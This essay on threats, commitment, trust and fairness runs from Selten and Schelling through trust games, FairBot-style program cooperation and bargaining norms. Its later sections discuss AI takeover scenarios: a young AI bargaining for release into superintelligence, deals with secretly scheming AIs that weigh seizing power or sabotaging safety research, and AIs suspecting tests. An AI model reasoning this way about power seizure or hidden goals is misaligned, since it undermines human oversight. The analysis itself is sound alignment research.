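*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) shows that this difficulty can persist even when an agent faces a series of rivals. A chain has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or fight at a cost to itself. The chain has no reason to fight the twentieth rival, because no later competitor remains to deter. Fighting the nineteenth would therefore not deter the twentieth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, as it does to each earlier round of a prisoner's dilemma whose length both players know. The result is paradoxical because fighting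 the first few rivals seems a sensible way to keep the others away.

The same reasoning applies to a B that faces 20 takers, one after another. If it never hits back, it loses 80. If hitting back at the first three deterred the other 17, it would lose only 15. Selten did not expect well-informed players to follow the backward argument, and thought that explaining their behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

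Trockel (1986) treats the credibility of threats as the crucial point in the debate and cites two models from 1982, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. In these models, deterrence can return if the rivals are slightly unsure what kind of opponent they face. Suppose the takers think there is a chance x that B always hits back. With one taker left, this doubt deters the taker only if x is at least 2/3. With two left, even a calm B has some reason to hit back at the first, because letting the theft pass would show that B is calm, and the second would then steal too.

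A calm B cannot hit back every time, because the second taker would then learn nothing from seeing it. Suppose B hits back just often enough that a second taker who sees it puts the chance that B is the fierce kind at 2/3. If the first taker puts that chance at x, it faces retaliation with a total probability of 3x/2, and it stays away once x reaches 4/9, which is (2/3)². Each further taker multiplies the x needed to deter the first by 2/3. If B cares equally about all the encounters, an x of (2/3)²⁰, or about 3 in 10,000, is enough to deter the first of 20 takers.

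The calm B in this model needs no emotion, but it benefits if takers believe that some agents hit back out of emotion or by a fixed rule. If every taker were certain that B was calm, its reputation would not deter them. Takers also have to know what happened to those before them, so hitting back in secret would leave B worse off without deterring anyone.

### Binding oneself in advance

An agent sometimes makes a threat only to tell the other side what it would do anyway. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) considers threats that an agent would have no incentive to carry out, and argues that the agent should change its own incentives beforehand, where the other side can see. In his example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it, or else forfeit $5,000. He would now refuse a higher price,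 and to convince the seller of this he only has to show the bet.

B can do the same by posting a bond of 2 that it forfeits if it ever lets a theft pass. B would then end up with −5 if it hit back, which is better than the −6 it would get by letting the theft pass. A sees the bond and stays away, so B neither forfeits the bond nor hits anyone. Because B doesn't have to retaliate when the threat works, it hardly matters how much retaliating would hurt B. Schelling notes that a driver in a new car can threaten to smash an old one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes it.

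The bond can fail if B can negotiate with the third party that holds it. After a theft, B would give the holder half a point to cancel the bond, because hitting back would take 1 point from B. The holder would accept, because it gets nothing if B retaliates. A foresees this too, so the bond doesn't deter A. To prevent this, the holder has to be someone B can't contact, or has to have so many other clients that a reputation for letting people off would hurt it more than B's offer would help.

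An agent can also give up control over whether it retaliates. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. A driver therefore gains by leaving the dispute to the insurer. Someone who visibly carries explosives that would go off in any assault may be safer than someone who could choose whether to detonate them. None of these devices requires a feeling, so a program could use any of them, but A has to see and understand them in time.

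Schelling also mentions in passing that the agent might pretend to want revenge so strongly that it would accept the damage to itself, although he thought this option was probably most available to people who really were vengeful.

### Anger as a guarantee

The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Robert Frank, in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, later turned this remark into a theory of the emotions. A calm person who works out that punishing a cheat isn't worth the trouble will let the cheat go, whereas an angry person will punish regardless of the personal cost (Collins 2012, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*). Frank proposed that natural selection favoured such passions because they act as commitments inside the mind.

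In the example, suppose anger makes hitting back worth an extra 2 to B. B's payoff from retaliating rises from −5 to −3, which is better than −4, so it will hit back. If A knows this, A leaves B alone, and B ends with 0. B wants revenge for its own sake, but benefits from the desire because it deters A, even though acting on it would lower B's material payoff from −4 to −5.

This works only if A can recognise the anger. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes a test that used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a pot of money and the other accepts the split or destroys the pot. Before making an offer, each proposer received a written demand and a short video of an actress, presented as the responder, with an angry or neutral face. When she demanded 70% of the pot, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry. Her expression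 made no difference when she demanded 50%, which proposers would have found believable anyway.

Anger seems to add credibility where it is lacking, since a general wish to placate angry people should have raised both kinds of offer. However, the stakes were one dollar and the actress sent a preset message, so the experiment shows that people treat an angry face as evidence but doesn't establish whether that evidence is reliable. If calm people could easily fake anger, others would have little reason to believe it. *Credible Threats* (2025) proposes a theory in which communicated threats interact with people's beliefs and emotions, and can therefore strongly affect behaviour where standard analyses predict no effect.

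Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, object to the game theory behind Frank's account. They read him as committed to "constrained maximization", David Gauthier's 1986 proposal that a rational agent can adopt a disposition to cooperate with others like itself and keep to it even when it would gain by breaking it. They regard that proposal as refuted. A common complaint against it is that an agent that prefers to hit back isn't acting against its own interests, because its payoffs already include that preference. The complaint applies to describing anger as a constraint on rational choice, but it doesn't change the calculation above, because an agent with the altered payoffs is still harder to rob.

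In this theory, anger changes what B prefers after a theft, and its outward signs let A know about the change. Other mechanisms could do both. A fixed rule in a program could do the first, and letting A read the program could do the second.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The calm B gets into trouble because it evaluates each act separately at the moment of acting. Some decision theorists argue that an agent should choose the policy that would serve it best and then carry it out. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, works this way. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, leads to similar conclusions when another agent can predict the choice. An agent using it considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a certain answer, both in its own action and in other agents' predictions of that action.

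If A predicts B's policy correctly, B gets 0 from hitting back and −4 from letting thefts pass. So B adopts a policy of hitting back and follows through, without needing a bond or anger. The prediction doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose A predicts B's policy correctly with probability a, and takes whenever it expects B to let the theft pass. If B retaliates, it loses 5 each time A is wrong, or 5(1 − a) on average. If B lets thefts pass, it loses 4 each time A is right, or 4a on average. Retaliating is better when a is more than 5/9. If A is right nine times out of ten, B loses 0.5 on average by retaliating and 3.6 by letting thefts pass. If A only guesses, the losses are 2.5 and 2, and B should let the theft pass.

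Defenders of policy choice and their critics disagree about what B should do when A takes anyway. Defenders point out that B could not have had the protection without being an agent that would give up 1 more in this situation. Critics reply that the protection has already failed, and that B is now choosing between losing 4 and losing 5. Both sides can agree that B would have wanted, beforehand, to be an agent that hits back. They differ on whether hitting back is then rational or is only a loss that follows from having been rational earlier.

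Policy reasoning can also count against giving in to threats. If every victim hands over a wallet, mugging becomes profitable and more people take it up. Muggers who were sure that nobody would ever pay would have nothing to gain from threatening people, though a mugger who wasn't sure might still shoot someone.

Of the ways in which B could come to follow through, only anger requires an emotion, and a built-in preference could replace even that.

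| What makes B hit back | Does B need an emotion? | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer attacks from A later | No | They will meet again, and A learns from the blow |
| Reputation with others | No, though a suspicion of one helps | Later takers find out what B did |
| A bond, a delegate or an automatic device | No | A sees it, and nobody can cancel it |
| Anger | Yes, or a preference with the same effect | A can recognise it |
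| A chosen policy | No | A can predict B better than by guessing |

Yudkowsky's claim about logic and instinct therefore depends on what the agent evaluates. If it evaluates only the consequences of each act of retaliation, a visible instinct to retaliate deters attackers better whenever they can tell that instinct from this kind of reasoning and retaliation would bring no later benefit. An AI reasoning from its present goals might then choose to install the instinct, for deterrence rather than speed. If the agent evaluates policies instead, it can deter the same attackers and still not retaliate where retaliation has no influence, for example when the attacker never considers how its victims respond. This works only if others can see that the agent reasons about policies, and they may find an instinct easier to recognize.

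### What commitment costs

A commitment to hit back does B little harm as long as B never has to act on it, but mistakes force B to act. Let h be the chance that B hits back after A has taken something, and m the chance that B hits back when A has done nothing. Taking is worth 4 − 6h to A, and leaving B alone is worth −6m, so A holds back only if h − m is at least 2/3. Deterrence thus depends on how much A's taking raises the chance of retaliation, and frequent retaliation does not help if much of it happens when A has done nothing.

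If B hits back after 90% of thefts and 10% of the time when nothing happened, the difference between the two rates is 0.8, and A doesn't steal. B still loses 0.1 a round to false alarms, and A loses 0.6 despite taking nothing. If B hits back 30% of the time when nothing happened, the difference falls to 0.6, and A does better by stealing every time. B then loses 4.9 a round, more than the 4 it would lose if it never hit back.

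B could restore deterrence by threatening a heavier blow. Schelling observed that a threat can't be too large as long as the other side believes it, because a successful threat is never carried out. But if B can mistake something else for an attack, it would sometimes strike that heavier blow when A had done nothing, and if A has its own commitment to retaliate, it will strike back.

Potential attackers can bind themselves too, and the advantage goes to whoever first makes a commitment that the other can see. In one of Schelling's examples, police officers carry numbered traffic tickets that they cannot erase, so an officer who writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver can no longer give in to the driver's threats. Similarly, if A visibly commits itself to taking before B has committed to anything, B can only make its own loss worse by promising to hit back.

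Both agents can end up worse off when neither can see what the other has done. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, and whose offers are final once signed. The buyer signs at $16,000 while the seller, who has not yet received the letter, signs at $19,000. Either price might have suited them both, but now no sale is possible. For A and B, the equivalent is a theft followed by retaliation, which leaves them with −2 and −5, the worst result for each.

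The danger may not be enough to stop B from committing. Let c be the chance that A has already bound itself to take. If B commits, it loses 5 when A is bound and nothing otherwise, so it loses 5c on average. If B does not commit, A takes whether or not it is bound, and B loses 4. Committing is better for B unless c is more than 80%, so it can be B's better option even when a damaging clash is more likely than not. The problem remains when agents choose policies. A can adopt a policy of taking no matter what B does, expecting B to foresee this and see no point in retaliating, while B reasons the same way about A. Decision theorists have not agreed on a rule for which of them should give way.

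B could limit the damage by leaving itself a way out, such as not retaliating if A can show the theft was a mistake. This would spare some innocent neighbours and give a trapped opponent room to retreat. But it would also give A a reason to make its thefts look like mistakes, and Schelling warned that a way out weakens the commitment.

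## Trust as prediction and verification

A threat or promise influences an agent only if the agent expects the other side to carry it out. An agent that has to go first in an exchange also needs some reason to expect that the other will then do its part. People usually call this expectation trust, but the word often means more than that.

### Relying on someone and trusting them

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. People who rely on someone act on a prediction about what that person will do, whatever that person's motive. People who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. A blackmailer relies on the victim's fear. Similarly, shoppers who no longer trust the strangers around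 them may still rely on security guards to scare off anyone who might poison the food. Trust in the moral sense also includes the belief that the other person owes one something and would do wrong by failing to provide it.

Some social scientists define trust without a moral component. Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition, quoted in Cohen (2023), *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust*, is based on probability. Calling people trustworthy means thinking them likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with them. Russell Hardin added a reason for this estimate, which he called encapsulated interest. In a passage from his 2002 book, reproduced by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, he writes that we trust people because they want their relationship with us to continue and so have a reason of their own to look after our interests.

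An agent with no idea of goodwill could trust in either of these senses. Some scholars object that this is not trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* cites Laurence Becker, who argued that trust of this kind is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power. Calling it reliance is less confusing.

### The trust game

Suppose a lender has 10 and can keep it or hand it to a borrower, who turns it into 30. The borrower can then return 15 or keep everything. Economists call this a trust game.

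| | Lender's payoff | Borrower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lender keeps the money | 10 | 0 |
| Lender lends and borrower returns half | 15 | 15 |
| Lender lends and borrower keeps everything | 0 | 30 |

If the lender thinks the borrower will return the money with probability p, lending is worth 15p on average and not lending is worth 10. The lender should therefore lend when p is above 2/3. The borrower's reasons affect this calculation only through p, so goodwill, habit, fear of the police and a line of code all lead to the same decision if they give the same p.

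If the two meet only once, the borrower does better by keeping 30 than by keeping 15. A lender who foresees this doesn't lend, and they end up with 10 and 0 instead of 15 each. If they meet repeatedly, the lender can refuse to lend again to a borrower who has kept everything. That borrower gets 30 once and nothing afterward, while a borrower who returns half every time gets 15/(1 − δ). Returning the money is at least as good when

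15/(1 − δ) ≥ 30,

or δ ≥ 1/2. At that point the borrower has the kind of interest that Hardin described, because future loans are worth at least as much as the extra 15.

A lender who refuses for only one round will not deter the borrower, who gains 15 now and loses 15 a round later, when the loss counts for less. Refusing for two rounds works if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. Refusing for three rounds works if δ is at least about 0.54.

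The lender can also use a loan to find out what the borrower is like. Suppose that some borrowers always return half and others always keep everything, and that the lender puts the chance of meeting a reliable one at p. If the first loan comes back, the lender goes on lending and gets 15 every round. If it doesn't, the lender gets nothing this time and keeps the 10 from then on. Making the first loan is worthwhile when

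p × 15/(1 − δ) + (1 − p) × 10δ/(1 − δ) > 10/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to p > 2(1 − δ)/(3 − 2δ). At δ = 0.9 this is only 1/6, compared with 2/3 for a single meeting.

Hardin emphasised in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* that people can only decide whether to trust using what they happen to know, and that bad experiences early in life may affect their capacity to trust later. Such distrust could persist as it does in the model, where a lender whose estimate has fallen below 1/6 never lends, and so never discovers that most borrowers would have paid.

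### What a prediction leaves out

These thresholds stay the same if the lender also believes the borrower owes the money. That moral belief matters more in situations the two never discussed or foresaw. Baier gives the example of a plumber who comes to clear her drains. She can't list the methods he may use because she isn't a plumber, and it wouldn't occur to her to forbid explosives. She counts on him to use his judgment and to mean her no harm. His record might look the same whether or not he had a secret grudge against her.

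A predictor could still treat goodwill, like greed, as a trait of some people that helps forecast what they will do. It would need the concept of goodwill but not the feeling. A predictor that lacked the concept and assumed that everyone acts from self-interest would expect every borrower to keep the money in the last round, so it would miss the chance to lend to people who return money because they said they would.

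Cohen objects that someone who only estimates probabilities has no relationship with the person they rely on, who may not even know they are being relied on. In his view, A trusts B by relying on a commitment B has made, and B then owes A what was promised. A treats B as someone who can act on an obligation, which Cohen considers a form of respect and a good in itself. He makes the same objection to Baier, because A can also judge B's goodwill without involving B. A pure predictor, however, treats a promise only as evidence or a change in incentives. If B breaks the promise, the predictor lowers its estimate, whereas a person who trusted B also has a complaint. In *Trust*, a later lecture, Baier adds that trust has its own feeling, which people notice mostly when they leave a safe neighbourhood for a tense one.

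An agent that lacks moral trust can still cooperate despite these differences, but they limit what it can offer a partner who wants respect as well as repayment.

### Programs that read each other

So far the lender has had to judge the borrower by its record and incentives, but it would need neither if it could read the borrower's decision rule. If the rule is "return half of whatever the loan becomes", lending is safe even when the two will meet only once. The borrower benefits too, because it receives 15 instead of nothing.

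In open-source game theory, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a set of programs in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots earn 3 each in a single prisoner's dilemma. A player who submits different code earns at most 1, because CliqueBot defects against it. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

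CliqueBot only compares its opponent's source code with its own, so it can cooperate without predicting what its opponent will do. But it defects against a program that behaves exactly as it does if the code is written slightly differently. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) expected a population of such programs to resemble a war between incompatible cliques.

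A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a remedy in which a program cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, because every chain of simulations ends with one that cooperates outright. At ε = 0.1, the chain is ten runs long on average. The program still cooperates in response to a share ε of defections, as generous tit for tat does, and the same calculation gives 1/3 as the largest safe value of ε.

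### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

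Each of two FairBots cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, settles which one happens. Suppose the axioms can prove, about some statement X, that if there is a proof of X, then X is true. By the theorem, the axioms can then prove X itself. The argument for the two FairBots goes as follows.

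1. Let X be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose there is a proof of X. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and would cooperate. X would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, so the axioms can prove it. They can prove that if there is a proof of X, then X is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of X.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

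By Löb's theorem, if the axioms can prove that a proof of X would make X true, then they can prove X. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of L, then X is true." Suppose there is a proof of L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the axioms can also prove that this proof exists. Combined with L, that gives a proof of X, so by our assumption X is true. We have now shown that if there is a proof of L, then X is true. This is L itself, so we have proved L, and X follows.

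The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. One possible program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more lenient than FairBot's. If there were a proof that both defect, each copy would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and, from slightly stronger axioms, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The table shows the payoff to the program in each row.

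| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's treatment of unconditional cooperators with a facetious example. A cold virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, with a small risk of a larger outbreak, but it doesn't. In the game's terms, the virus is cooperating, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it. Barasz and colleagues concede that this would change if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, since one might then negotiate with it.

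### What verification requires

FairBot needs access to the other program's code, a guarantee that this code is what will run, and the ability to reason about it. A real program also has to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that two FairBots that search only for proofs up to a length limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough. If it is too low, both defect. Levine lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

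Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They thought that the perfectly reliable exchange of code was artificial and that the computations might take intractably long. A 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) supports their caution. Programs received each other's source code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top programs ignored it.

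Partial information about another program can still help sustain cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only a belief about which program they face. In their experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in a simulated population where the more successful programs spread.

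### A promise that only a superintelligence could keep

Humans can't read an AI's decision rule the way FairBot reads a program. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what this means for a bargain in which a young AI that humans could still shut down asks them to let it grow into a superintelligence. In return, it promises to spend a significant part of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. Humans would have to carry out their side of the bargain first, and they could do so only once.

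Yudkowsky and Soares give three reasons to refuse. Two follow from their view of promises, described earlier. They think training is unlikely to give the AI human honour, and that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. The third is that humans couldn't tell whether a promise would still hold once the AI had matured. Even a sincere AI might be wrong about what it would choose later, and if it offered tools for checking its mind, humans wouldn't know whether they worked.

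They compare the humans to someone who can buy a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should accept if it has more than an 80% chance of running. But if the salesmen can tell which customers know about cars and show broken cars to the rest, that chance depends on who is buying, and a salesman who is honest with every mechanic might still cheat this buyer.

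This comparison also answers the argument that desperate humans should take a chance on the young AI's promise. If a reckless developer were two months away from building an AI that would kill everyone, humans would have so little to lose that even a small chance of the young AI keeping its promise might seem worth taking. But if they would release it whatever they thought of its promise, it gains nothing by being the kind of AI that keeps one. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the AI would have a practical reason to keep its word only if humans could recognise the AIs that would keep such promises and would refuse to release the others. FairBot's opponents have a reason to cooperate because FairBot treats them this way.

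Two of the three reasons rest on assumptions that could be false. The claim about honour depends on a forecast about training. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable humans may keep deals, but they expect this to fail at superintelligence, and they note that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. The claim about punishment depends on the AI ending up stronger than everyone else, including other AIs. If several AIs of similar strength had to keep dealing with one another, one that broke a promise to humans might lose its partners, but only if the others took this as evidence of how it would treat them. Even if either assumption were false, humans still couldn't check in advance whether the AI would keep its word.

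### Deals that don't depend on that promise

*Making deals with early schemers* (Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) proposes a different kind of bargain, with AIs that secretly have their own goals but are still too weak to have much chance of seizing power. Such an AI could do its part now, for example by revealing its goals or helping with safety research, and humans would pay it later. This reverses the roles in the trust game, because the AI is the lender and has to judge whether humans will pay.

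Suppose that seizing power would be worth 100 to an AI but has a 2% chance of success, and that humans offer it something worth 5 to help with research instead. The attempt is worth 2 on average, so the AI should accept if it thinks humans are more than 40% likely to deliver. The deal works only if the AI has a low chance of seizing power and has goals that humans are able and willing to serve. Humans also need some way to check the research, or an AI that sabotaged it could claim the same benefit.

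The AI's estimate of 40% may be hard to reach. Lukas Finnveden points out in *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that humans control what an AI remembers and sees, and often test AIs with invented situations. An AI that received a genuine offer would therefore have good reason to suspect another test. He argues that developers should adopt a policy of honesty toward AIs and enable AIs to recognise when it applies. The policy works only if developers follow it consistently enough to earn a reputation for honesty, and if AIs can learn of that reputation.

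Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), model humans and AIs with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side has reason to attack first. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that the two sides can trade in a long series of small exchanges. Each exchange would put little at risk, and both sides would lose the gains from later exchanges if they fought. This works only if the AIs want things they can buy, their work is valuable to humans, and courts enforce contracts against humans as well as AIs. Each side must also continue to gain more by trading than by taking what it wants by force.

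These proposals avoid Yudkowsky and Soares's objection because they don't rely on a superintelligence keeping an old promise out of gratitude or honour. But the trading arrangement has to last as AIs become more capable. If they become able to take everything at little risk, they will be in the same position as a borrower in the last round.

### Creatures too weak to retaliate

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make humans feel the effects of their resentment. He thought compassion would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. The creatures would own only what people chose to leave them.

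The earlier theft example shows why resentment has to have effects. In that example, A was deterred from taking 4 from B by a more than 2/3 chance of losing 6. If retaliation makes A lose L instead, the chance has to exceed 4/L, which is 80% when L is 5. When L is below 4, A gains from the theft even if B is certain to retaliate. Anger, reputation or a commitment can make retaliation more certain but can't increase A's loss, so none of them can protect B when B is this weak.

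The lender, the weak party in the trust game, can retaliate only by refusing to lend again. The condition that δ must be at least 1/2 assumes that the borrower can't then take the 10 by force. If it can, and nobody will punish it, even a borrower that cares a lot about the future has no reason to return anything and will take the money every round.

Baier argues that promises and contracts also work best between people who have roughly equal power to punish each other for a breach. Slaves and young children didn't fully have the right to make promises, and a wife whose property and work became her husband's at marriage had little left to promise. Baier objects to moral theories that model every obligation on voluntary agreement, because many people deal mostly with others who are much stronger or weaker than they are.

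Weak creatures can sometimes protect themselves by combining. If each creature can make A lose only 1, five acting together can deter a theft of 4, but each has to rely on the others to join in. A court or another powerful third party could also punish A for them. Weak creatures without such allies may still be able to predict how A will treat them, but they can't change it by threatening to retaliate or to stop cooperating.

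## What fairness does when many agreements are possible

Agents that can hurt each other still need to know which acts to retaliate against. The folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain many different agreements, but it doesn't determine which one they should enforce or which acts breach it. For example, a lobster crew that sets traps in the northern half of the bay breaches one possible agreement but complies with another.

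In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, the economist Ken Binmore (2006) argues that the hard problem is choosing among the many cooperative equilibria, and complains that the fuss about tit for tat has obscured it. The prisoner's dilemma also obscures this problem, because only one of its outcomes looks like cooperation.

A fairness standard determines both which agreement to choose and what counts as breaking it. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, define a norm by the behaviour that complies with it, a test for whether someone has departed from it, and the behaviour that follows a departure. A program can have all three without any sense of justice, but someone or something has to supply them.

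### Three ways to divide ten units

A and B have ten units to divide. If A receives x units, its utility is x and B's is 2(10 − x). If they can't agree, both get zero. Efficiency doesn't narrow the choice among divisions that use all ten units, because in each of them one agent can gain only if the other loses.

Three well-known rules each give a different division. Maximizing the sum of the utilities, 20 − x, gives x = 0. Equalizing the utilities means x = 20 − 2x, so x ≈ 6.67. Maximizing their product, 2x(10 − x), gives x = 5.

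| Rule | A's units | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Equal utilities | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Largest product | 5 | 5 | 10 |

All three rules are impartial, since swapping the names of the agents would only swap their shares. They differ in how they treat the 2 in B's utility. If the units are doses of medicine and B is twice as ill, the 2 reflects a real difference between the agents. If A counts paperclips and B counts lives, their utilities have no common measure, and the 2 could just as well be 1/2. With 1/2, maximizing the sum would give A everything, equalizing utilities would give A 3.33 units, and maximizing the product would still give A 5.

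John Nash proposed the product rule in 1950. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule that is unaffected by rescaling. It gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have received, which here is also 5 units each. The two rules can disagree, so agents that can't compare their utilities may still have more than one division to choose from. If A's utility is its share of a pie and B's is the square root of its own share, Nash's rule gives A two thirds of the pie, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A about 0.618 of it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) discusses these rules for learning programs and concludes that choosing between them means choosing an axiom rather than an optimiser. A better learning algorithm would only come closer to the division set by its designer's chosen rule.

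The result also depends on what each agent gets if they fail to agree. If A could get 2 without B's help, Nash's rule would maximize the product of the gains over that fallback, (x − 2) × 2(10 − x), and give A 6 units. If A could get 9 by fighting and leave B with nothing, the rule would give A 9.5. Designers have to specify this fallback, but according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* they usually leave it implicit.

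An agent without a standard can sometimes find a substitute in the bargaining itself. Let A and B take turns making offers, with each round of delay multiplying the value of an agreement by δ. Whoever is responding accepts an offer that is worth as much as waiting to make its own. If A proposes first, it gets a share of

(1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B).

When both have δ = 0.9, A gets 5.26 units, and A's share approaches 5 as they become more patient. If B's δ is only 0.8, A gets 7.14. Neither needs to think its share is fair, but they need a procedure for making offers, and each must know how patient the other is.

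Being able to leave is another substitute for fairness. An agent that can get four units from someone else has no reason to accept three. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* argues that when individuals choose their partners, their other opportunities determine what share of the gains each receives. Two agents with no other possible partners can't settle the division this way.

### When each side enforces its own standard

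Suppose A and B divide ten new units every round. A considers a division fair if it gives them equal utilities, and B considers it fair if it maximizes the product of their utilities. A takes 6.67 units. This is 1.67 more than B's rule allows, so B refuses to divide the next ten and both get nothing. By A's rule, A did nothing wrong and B broke off without cause, so A refuses the following round. Each is "nice" by its own standard, because neither thinks it defected first. Forgiveness helps less here than it does after an accidental defection, because the offence recurs whenever cooperation resumes.

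*How Norms Can Generate Conflict* (Winter, Rauhut and Helbing, 2012) models how strong commitment to a norm can prevent a deal. If someone's norm entitles them to a share N and they receive a smaller share x, their utility is x − k(N − x), where k measures their commitment to the norm. Refusing gives zero, so they accept any share of at least kN/(1 + k). Suppose one partner did 80% of the work and believes in reward by effort, while the other believes in equal shares. Their norms entitle them to 0.8 and 0.5. At k = 1 they will accept as little as 0.4 and 0.25, so a deal is possible. At k = 4 they need at least 0.64 and 0.4, which add up to more than the whole, so no division is acceptable to both.

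Two egoists (k = 0) would always reach a deal, although the one responding to the offer might get almost nothing. Partners who share a norm can agree however strongly they hold it. Winter and colleagues had people produce and then divide a sum of money, and found widespread conflict among those who followed different norms.

Stastny and colleagues studied the problem in trained programs in 2021. They imagined two companies that train agents separately and deploy them without agreeing on a norm. In their simplest game, each agent chooses B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. B gives the larger total, while S is better for the worse-off agent. Choosing between B and S with a coin toss that both agents can see gives the largest product of average payoffs.

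Some of the agents used a form of tit for tat. Each learned one policy that maximised a chosen measure of welfare and another that punished. It switched to the second when it detected that the other agent had departed from the first. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs. These pairs usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game. In games with several reasonable outcomes, they did a little worse if both agents used the same measure of welfare, and much worse if they used different ones.

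One of these games used a grid with two kinds of coin, one that the agents could take only by stepping on it together and one that an agent could take alone. Always taking coins together produced the largest total but favoured one agent, so under a standard that penalised inequality, the other could sometimes take a coin alone. Agents that maximised the total classified some of these moves as defection and punished them. On a scale where 0 is failed cooperation and 1 is the best result under either standard, agents with different standards scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped positions. The likely reason is that conflict starts only when the disadvantaged agent claims extra coins, which it never does if it is the one maximising the total.

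The remedy was to give each agent a list of standards. Before punishing the other agent, it checked whether the other's behaviour fitted a different standard, and if so it chose again from its own list. In the bad seating, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the agent that had maximised the total became flexible, and to 0.69 when the other did. But a flexible agent ends up accepting an inflexible agent's terms. A greedy agent can also use the list to justify its behaviour. In the ten-unit example, B can take everything and appear to follow the largest-sum rule, provided A believes what B says about its utility. The experiments avoided this problem by assuming that each agent knew the other's payoffs.

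More recent work uses language models. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) gives its agents opposing ethical frameworks, drawn from philosophical texts, and has them negotiate an allocation that cannot satisfy every framework. It concludes that alignment doesn't guarantee fairness, which depends on how the agents deliberate. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews experiments in which training for reward made bargains more lopsided, and proposes enforcing fairness constraints while the agents negotiate. These constraints could stop training from eroding a fairness standard, but whoever writes them still has to choose the standard.

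### Disagreeing without inviting exploitation

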